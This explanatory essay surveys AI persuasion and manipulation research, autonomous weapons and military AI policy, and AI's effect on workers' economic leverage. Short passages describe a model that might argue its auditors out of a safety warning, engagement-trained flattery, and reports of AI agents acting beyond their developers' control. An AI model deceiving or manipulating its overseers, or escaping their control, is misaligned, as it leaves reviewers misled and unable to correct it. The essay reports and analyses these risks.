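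Researchers often don't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion, which covers both honest argument and trickery. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an evaluation of advanced models, treats persuasion and manipulation as one risk and takes a significant shift in opinion as the sign of both. By that measure, a chatbot that used good evidence to talk someone out of a false belief would score as badly as one that tricked someone into believing it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, calling persuasion a legitimate part of democratic debate that becomes dangerous under particular conditions, such as foreign interference or the manipulation of vulnerable people.

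### Two hard cases

Suppose a council wants to close a library and sets up a chatbot to discuss the plan with residents. The chatbot tells them that visits have fallen by 30% in five years, that closing the library would save £200,000 a year and that another library is a mile away. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out that visits fell after the council halved the opening hours.

A fact-checker would find nothing to correct. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay on AI and journalism, points out that such a text can only be "frame-checked", which is much harder. Lawyers select their facts too, but a jury knows which side each lawyer is on and hears from both. So it matters a lot whether residents know that the council built the chatbot to win them over. If it poses as a neutral source, it deceives them about its purpose, though not about the library. It is closer to ordinary advocacy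 if its purpose is clear.

A companion app, which simulates a friend or partner, may make few claims that anyone could check. Suppose the app praises everything a lonely user writes and sends him a hurt message whenever he tries to log off, because the company has found that this keeps people subscribed. The message makes him feel guilty about leaving but gives him no reason to stay, although he may enjoy the treatment, and friends flatter each other too. One rough test for manipulation is whether the message would still work if he understood why the app sent it. For some users it would, since they already know what they are paying for.

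If the company rewarded the model for long conversations during training, the model may have learned to flatter without anyone intending it. That is still manipulation under a definition based on how the influence works, but a law that requires a manipulative purpose might not cover it.

### What each field fears

Ethics researchers worry most about people like the user of the companion app. In their view, he is harmed by losing autonomy, the ability to make his own decisions, even if he loses no money. They are especially concerned about children and people who are ill or isolated.

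Economists are more likely to notice manipulation in sales, where a firm's chatbot can steer customers towards whichever subscription earns the firm the most. If the chatbot moves 3% of a million customers from a £50 annual plan to a £70 one they don't need, the firm gains £600,000 a year. Each of those customers loses £20 a year, which is too little for most people to complain about. Competition may not help if customers never realize that the advice was bad.

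Security researchers fear fraud and influence operations by hostile states. Both used to need a lot of staff to write messages and keep up conversations with victims, but AI removes much of that need.

Safety researchers add that an AI might manipulate people without anyone directing it to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a system with objectives its makers did not intend could use persuasion on the people who audit it. For example, a model helping a company review a safety test could argue skilfully that a warning sign is a false alarm, and it might have to convince only one reviewer.

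Researchers in different fields thus blame different culprits, and most of the fields have little direct evidence of how often the harm occurs. The best experiments measure only how far a chatbot can shift political opinions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and was later published in *Science*. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

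Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two same-sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

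The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. In their most successful method, the model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had suggested that AI might gain an advantage this way, and compared it to having a team of speechwriters. The method raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, which roughly matched that of a much larger commercial model. A campaign or a criminal with modest resources could use this method on an open model, whatever safeguards the leading developers adopt.

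Personalization, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the British result. The British experiments were far larger, but the American ones concerned more controversial issues.

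Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than this basic instruction. However, the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings shifted opinions by 15.9 points and produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Of these, 30% were inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

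The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. A model that the researchers told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. Co-author David Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The results are hard to classify because each false claim looks like a mistake, but an operator who chose these settings knowing the error rate could hardly deny responsibility.

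*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained after a month. The effect was larger among people who opposed the candidate than among existing supporters. In Massachusetts, chatbots arguing about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs had effects of more than ten points, perhaps because voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump.

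Vargiu and Nai compare these figures to political advertising, which typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison slightly overstates the chatbots' effect, since a person can move from 40 to 43 on a scale of support and still vote the same way. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiment tests open persuasion fairly well but is a poor guide to what a concealed chatbot could do.

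### AI against expert persuaders

Advertisements are a weak benchmark, so Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

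| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points in that round.

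When the researchers held the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

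In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Much of the same team had already found, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), that AI could raise the share of people signing a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the AI's effects on people's actions had no apparent correlation with its effects on their attitudes, so attitude changes may predict behaviour poorly.

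The effects had faded when 2,782 participants rated the political issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These results are strong evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled strangers in typed conversation, though a trusted friend or a salesperson in the same room might do better. They are less clearly evidence of manipulation, because the models were mostly instructed to supply facts, as a good arguer does. But a typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. Participants were almost no more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were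 false. Giving people reasons respects their judgment only if they have a chance to use it, and a fast enough stream of arguments may prevent that.

### Swarms of fake people

A large group of chatbots could influence people by making a debate look settled, whereas a single chatbot has to win the argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms.

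Suppose 200 residents discuss the library on a local forum, and 60 favour closing it. If an operator adds 200 fake residents who all favour closure, apparent support rises from 30% to 65%. Readers who are influenced by their neighbours' views may change their minds, and opponents may stop posting. Older networks of fake accounts tried this too, but tended to repeat the same text at the same times, which made them easier to detect. AI agents that each have their own style, history and posting habits would be harder to tell from a real campaign. A swarm of these agents could also bombard a journalist with abuse, or fill websites with propaganda so that future models learn from it.

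Swarms are an easier case than the library chatbot because even if every post were accurate, the operator would still be deceiving readers about how many people hold the view and whether they reached it independently. This may be why the paper attracted such a varied group of 22 authors, including Nick Bostrom, the AI critic Gary Marcus, the computer security researcher Dawn Song, the journalist Maria Ressa and several psychologists who study misinformation.

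The paper by Schroeder and colleagues, however, is a warning and contains no experiment with a swarm. They call the harms conditional and say that much depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They also cite Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of a human-run operation, but lower production costs don't by themselves put posts in front of more people.

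### Reach, attention and prior beliefs

The experiments paid people to have long political conversations, which most people avoid. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that a message must reach people before they can accept it. After two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign, they concluded that traditional campaigning was much easier to scale and that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

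Ben Tappin, who worked on both sets of Hackenburg's experiments, makes a similar point in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. A campaign can buy an advertisement in an afternoon. Suppose the advertisement reaches ten million people and shifts each by a tenth of a point. To match its total effect, a chatbot that shifts people by 13 points would need about 77,000 people to talk to it for 14 minutes each, or nearly 18,000 hours in total.

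Prior beliefs and habits are another obstacle. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. Campaigns that use AI may also annoy the people they contact. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which covers the US and UK, warns that such outreach could do harm that persuasion experiments don't measure if voters see it as damaging to public debate.

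Some of these points have good replies. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them have the reach that a campaign would have to buy. Prior beliefs were also less of a barrier in the 2026 experiments than one might expect. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters more for a companion chatbot used daily than for a one-off survey.

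The limits on reach also protect elections much better than they protect individuals. A fraudster needs a victim to believe a story only until the payment goes through. A lonely user opens the companion app himself, and a safety reviewer has to read what the model writes, so neither is hard to reach. The sceptics are probably right that AI won't soon swing many national votes by conversation alone, but their evidence has little bearing on most of what the four fields fear.

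### A legal ban and company policies

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and has a similar harm requirement.

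This protects ordinary persuasion but leaves out a good deal. The library chatbot would probably fall outside the law, since it is hard to show that a misleading conversation about opening hours did anyone significant harm. The firm that costs each customer £20 might too. A companion app that drove an isolated teenager to self-harm would be a much stronger case, although lawyers could argue over whether flattery that emerged from training was "purposefully" manipulative. An anonymous swarm run from abroad may well break the law, but regulators would first have to find its operator.

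OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation in 2025. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. It said it would address the risk in other ways, including through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. In September, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework, covering models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause harm on a severe scale.

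OpenAI's approach makes some sense for influence operations, which it can detect from how customers use its models. It is less suited to a model that misleads its own overseers, because no customer has broken the rules. A usage policy also wouldn't restrain a developer whose own product flatters people to keep them talking. Schroeder and colleagues want laboratories to submit models to standard persuasion tests, which would be closer to Google DeepMind's approach. But no policy at a leading laboratory would cover the small open model that Hackenburg and colleagues made about 50% more persuasive.

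### Where the fields agree

All four fields have reason to treat manipulation as a priority, though a survey that lists "disinformation" will not cover the cases of the grieving bank customer and the reviewer. The fields agree that AI makes skilled, patient conversation cheap for everybody, but they differ on who is to blame. Economists and ethics researchers often blame a legitimate company with a profitable product, security researchers blame an enemy or a criminal, and safety researchers may blame the model.

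The remedies follow from this. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true, and to let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. These measures should appeal to security researchers, and to ethics researchers as long as dissidents can stay anonymous, but they do nothing about a companion app whose user knows it is an AI. Vargiu and Nai suggest that companies tell people when they are talking to an AI and what it was trained to achieve. Few people in any of the fields would object, and disclosing the training goal would help the library's users and the economist's customers. Disclosing that it is an AI may do less than supporters hope, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

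## How much do researchers agree on autonomous weapons and military AI?

Researchers from several fields campaigned together against autonomous weapons years before the 2023 dispute divided many of them. They agree less about other military AI, including two uses that people often confuse with autonomous weapons. One is targeting software, which proposes targets to a commander who decides whether to attack. The other is AI in nuclear forces, which can help interpret signs of an incoming attack or advise on a response. A treaty banning weapons that attack on their own might not restrict either use.

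### Weapons that choose their own targets

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy any tank within a ten-kilometre square. The drone's software compares its camera images to patterns learned from pictures of tanks, and the drone attacks if the match is close enough, without anyone looking at the image first. If the software mistakes a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank, every drone running that software is likely to make the same mistake, whereas human pilots would probably disagree about some of the tractors.

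Autonomy also makes large attacks cheaper because they need fewer people. If each remotely piloted drone needs its own pilot, an attack by 10,000 drones takes 10,000 pilots. A few dozen people could launch the same attack with autonomous drones, and at $500 each the drones would cost $5 million. If the defenders stopped 95% of them, 500 would still get through. A militia might be able to afford such an attack. A government that wanted to kill members of one ethnic group could also use one if it doubted that its soldiers would obey.

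A government that loses machines instead of soldiers has less to explain to its public, so it may go to war more readily. Two automated forces could also start a fight that neither government ordered. For example, one side's system might classify a sharp turn by an enemy drone as an attack and fire. The enemy's system could then fire back, and the commanders could find out only after a minute of combat.

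There are no good public figures on how often armies already use autonomous weapons. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), activists say that forces have deployed drones that can strike independently, but only in a few cases.

### Targets proposed to a commander

Targeting software combines phone records, drone footage and other intelligence into a list of people or buildings to attack. A person stays in charge, at least formally. The danger is that the commander approves a list with many mistakes.

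Suppose a city has 500,000 adults, of whom 5,000 are enemy fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It lists 4,500 fighters and 4,950 civilians, so more than half the people on the list are civilians. An officer who spent half an hour on each name would need more than 4,700 hours to check them all. At 20 seconds each, the officer would finish in about 53 hours but would catch very few of the errors.

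In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources were six unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a ban on attacks without human authorization would not have prevented these strikes, because a person authorized each one.

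### Nuclear warning and command

Early warning systems produced false alarms long before modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

Better software could make such alarms rarer without making them safe to act on. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, the system would detect any real attack, and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 1%. If AI cuts the chance of a false alarm to one in 100,000, that figure rises to about 9%, so about 10 out of 11 alarms are still false. But officers who have seen fewer false alarms may be more likely to believe the next alarm, and they might have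 only minutes to decide.

In the survey of American security professionals by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 42 people answered questions on nuclear weapons. Half thought the risks of adding AI to nuclear command, control and communications outweighed the benefits, and 21% were positive. When asked for the three biggest risks, 62% included mistaken or ambiguous recommendations from AI, and 62% included automation bias under time pressure. Respondents feared an accidental war more than sabotage. Some worried that a weaker nuclear state would build a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically, and that it would malfunction.

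Several respondents could imagine trusting a program whose reasoning an engineer can trace, but not a language model, because nobody would have time to check its output in a crisis. They saw the clearest benefit in monitoring compliance with arms control treaties, where analysts have time to check the results.

The most widely accepted rule is that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it for the United States and China in November 2024. The rule doesn't cover AI that informs the decision, so a president could follow it and still launch missiles because of a false warning from AI. In the foreword to the survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and a co-author point out that American policy keeps AI away from launch decisions while AI enters the sensing, warning and advisory systems around them.

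### A coalition that began before the dispute

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute presented an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Stuart Russell, who became one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, and Yann LeCun, who later dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Stephen Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky also signed. The letter argued that if any major power developed these weapons, others would follow, and the weapons would spread widely because they need no rare materials.

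The human rights campaign Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 300 organizations, has demanded binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2013, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly asked states to agree on a ban by 2026, and Pope Leo XIV has since supported the cause.

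Technology workers have been less reliable allies, mainly because their employers can overrule them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

The coalition therefore includes ethics researchers, safety researchers, roboticists, lawyers and some security specialists, though few economists have been prominent in it. Its members have begun to borrow each other's arguments. In November 2026 the Red Cross, a humanitarian organization, made an argument associated with safety researchers. It said that rules had become more urgent because AI systems had shown they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso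 para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Attacks in July by AI agents under test had made this argument easier to believe.

### Dignity, failure and proliferation

Many ethics researchers object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons work. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible. Suppose a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers warned the army that the weapon might make mistakes, the commander could not have predicted this one, and punishing a machine is pointless. One reply is that a commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon is reckless, and the law could hold him responsible for whatever the weapon does.

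The argument from dignity is harder to answer with a new law. Its proponents believe that a person who understands what a death means should make any decision to kill, and that a machine treats its victim as only a pattern of data. Sceptics reply that landmines and artillery shells don't understand death either. But most countries have banned landmines, which makes them a weak example for the sceptics.

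Safety researchers worry more about failure. Tests can't cover everything that happens on a battlefield, because an enemy deliberately creates conditions the weapon's designers did not expect. Shanahan and his co-author say the Pentagon learned from its early military AI that algorithms fail where the data are dirtiest, testing is weakest and the stakes are highest.

Security researchers worry most about proliferation and arms races. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by three news organizations into a proposal for Russia to trade combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI technology. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly believes that a Russian drone already in service has benefited. One survey respondent compared autonomous weapons that target people to weapons of mass destruction, adding that "we don't generally sell WMDs in supermarkets".

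The same improvements would not resolve all of these objections. A weapon that never misidentified a target would remove much of the safety objection, but it would not address the objection about dignity, and it would make proliferation worse because more governments and armed groups would want one.

### The case for autonomy

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't get frightened or want revenge, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot to protect himself. If, for example, soldiers wrongly killed civilians in 4% of attacks and machines did so in 2%, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

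This is a serious argument, but it needs evidence that few people outside the armed forces could check. It also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. If machines halve the error rate but are so cheap that an army attacks three times as often, the number of attacks that wrongly kill civilians rises by half.

The case for defensive systems is stronger. Many warships have guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor could not react in time. They fire close to the ship, mostly at objects rather than people, and a person can switch them off. Even the Red Cross would restrict weapons like these, not ban them. It wants to ban weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict or control, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

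Drones in Ukraine are a harder case. When an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone can reach its target only if it can complete the attack by itself. A ban limited to weapons that target people might still let Ukraine use such drones against tanks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a treaty protocol in 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

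Opponents of a treaty can also argue that nobody could enforce it. A software update could allow a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack on its own, and an inspector who examined it before the update would find nothing wrong. Supporters can reply that a treaty would still discourage companies from selling autonomous weapons openly and armies from training with them. That would help more against mass production than against a government determined to cheat in secret.

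### What American security professionals would forbid

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked all their respondents about warfare. The top concern about military AI, which 62% placed among their top three, was that it would speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them. Fully autonomous lethal systems had the second-highest score, followed by the possibility that an enemy's AI would erode American technological superiority. But only 2% saw no significant opportunities in military AI, and majorities chose cyber defence (73%) and intelligence analysis (61%) as areas where it could help most.

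The survey offered a list of red lines and asked which ones respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
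| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The 40-point gap between nuclear decisions and lethal autonomy probably exists in large part because a general gives up very little by promising that a human will decide on nuclear war, but could lose a battle by promising that a human will authorize every drone strike. The wording may matter too, since some respondents might accept autonomy in a gun that defends a ship but not in a drone that hunts people.

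Even 56% may be too high for the profession as a whole, because people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, had also organized the 2015 letter. Still, the respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries, so they were hardly a group of activists.

On diplomacy, 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to reduce the risk. More than a third chose the highest rating, "extremely concerned", for the lack of international norms for military AI, and nobody gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk on the list. At the survey's launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute urged American officials to have detailed discussions with China about AI in nuclear and military systems (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National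 Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The two red lines with the least support in the table had caused a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shortly before the survey began. Anthropic's model Claude was running on the department's classified networks, and the department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

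Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. The Defense Department held that the law already limited what it could do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for firms that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

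The rest of the industry split. xAI accepted the department's terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits. But within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department, which it said protected the same limits. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Microsoft and a group of former military leaders backed Anthropic in court.

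These supporters could have had different reasons. A civil liberties lawyer may care mostly about surveillance, while a large government supplier may fear the same punishment. The alliance on weapons is also likely to be temporary. Amodei objects because today's models are unreliable, so he might drop his objection if a future model passed its tests, while someone who objects on grounds of dignity would not. Contract terms are also a weak safeguard, since a government that dislikes one company's conditions can buy from another.

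### The treaty talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, has moved faster. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that mainly arranged further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a stronger text that called for negotiations on rules. The United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in opposing it. Nine states abstained, including China, which says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are right. In Excélsior, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French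 Institute of International Relations called this position a calculated ambiguity.

In September, 128 members of the CCW agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They had to decide at a review conference in Geneva in November whether to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted one, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted negotiations to take one year.

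The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate had been watered down. The legal scholar Rain Liivoja said nobody wanted the decision but everyone could grudgingly live with it, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

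Nakamitsu's optimism has some basis, because the experts must now draft an instrument rather than just exchange views. But the consensus rule still applies, and the states that refused to promise a binding treaty in November can refuse again in 2028.

### A ban, human control or national policy

Nearly everyone in these debates says that humans should remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about what that requires. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want a binding treaty that bans some weapons and restricts the rest. Others put more emphasis on a general rule of human control, which 50 countries, including France, called urgent in October 2026. A US Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The department can decide what is appropriate and can change the directive at any time.

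A rule of human control attracts the most support partly because it is vague. It could require a pilot to watch every strike, an officer to approve each name on a list, or a commander to choose the area and time and leave the drones to select and attack targets. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target exercises control in one sense but hardly any in another. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs, and how many targets he may approve in a day. Those details would also apply to targeting software, which armies may be even less willing to restrict.

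Some observers and former military officials think supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should prepare to negotiate it outside the CCW, so that no single country can block it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines came about this way after talks under the CCW produced only weaker restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also begin without the countries that make the most advanced ones. Its supporters would then have to hope that it made the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

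## What happens to people's economic leverage if AI replaces their labour?

Economic leverage is the influence people have because others need their labour, taxes or spending. A nurse can ask for a raise because the hospital needs her, and a government that relies on income tax has reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and employed. Economists mostly study what AI does to wages. Some safety researchers ask what would make governments and companies serve people whose work they no longer need. Ethics researchers point out that workers can lose bargaining power even if they keep their jobs.

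### How the price of AI caps a wage

An insurer might pay a clerk $20 an hour to process one claim an hour. If AI can process a claim equally well for $3, the insurer has no reason to pay a person more than $3 for that hour. The clerk can still earn $20 elsewhere if there is other work that AI does badly or at greater cost. AI limits her overall earning power only once it can do that other work cheaply too.

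Much AI work still needs checking. If the clerk spends six minutes checking each claim, processing it costs $5, of which $3 is for the AI and $2 is for her time. She may still be worth $20 an hour, but she now handles ten claims an hour, so the insurer needs as many clerks as before only if it receives ten times as many claims. That is unlikely, because cheaper processing doesn't cause more car accidents.

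Economists often describe how easily machines can replace people with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A[aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital (including AI), L is labour, A is productivity and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which firms increase their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If firms pay for labour and capital according to what an extra unit of each adds to output, the ratio of labour's income to capital's is ((1−a)/a) × (L/K)^((σ−1)/σ).

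Labour might start with 60% of income, roughly its share in the United States, or $1.50 for every $1 that goes to capital. If the amount of capital quadruples and σ is 2, labour gets $0.75 for every $1 that goes to capital, and its share drops to 43%. If σ is 0.5, labour gets $6 and its share grows to 86%. If σ is 1, labour's share stays at 60%.

Wages can rise even as workers' share of output falls. When σ is 2, quadrupling capital nearly doubles output. Workers' share drops from 60% to 43%, but their total pay rises by 40%. Extra capital stops raising wages only when AI and people are perfect substitutes, as they are for the $3 claim.

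### Wages when AI can do almost everything

The formula treats σ and *a* as fixed, but AI also changes which tasks machines can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many tiny tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to do them. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. At first, automation raises wages because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, wages fall because many people compete for the few tasks left.

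In this model, labour earns more than capital as long as the ratio of capital to labour, K/L, is greater than Φ/(1−Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, labour loses this advantage once machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%. In one calculation with that ratio, wages rose until machines could do a little over 80% of the tasks and then fell by about 85%. Workers could therefore benefit from automation for a long time and still lose most of their wages as the last tasks are automated.

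Investment can delay or reverse the fall, because adding machines makes human workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulated this race between automation and investment in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines learn 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Keep growing roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
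| AGI in five years | Machines can do everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Machines learn many tasks quickly, but some remain very hard | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

These outcomes depend heavily on the assumptions. If production also requires a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and that resource earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

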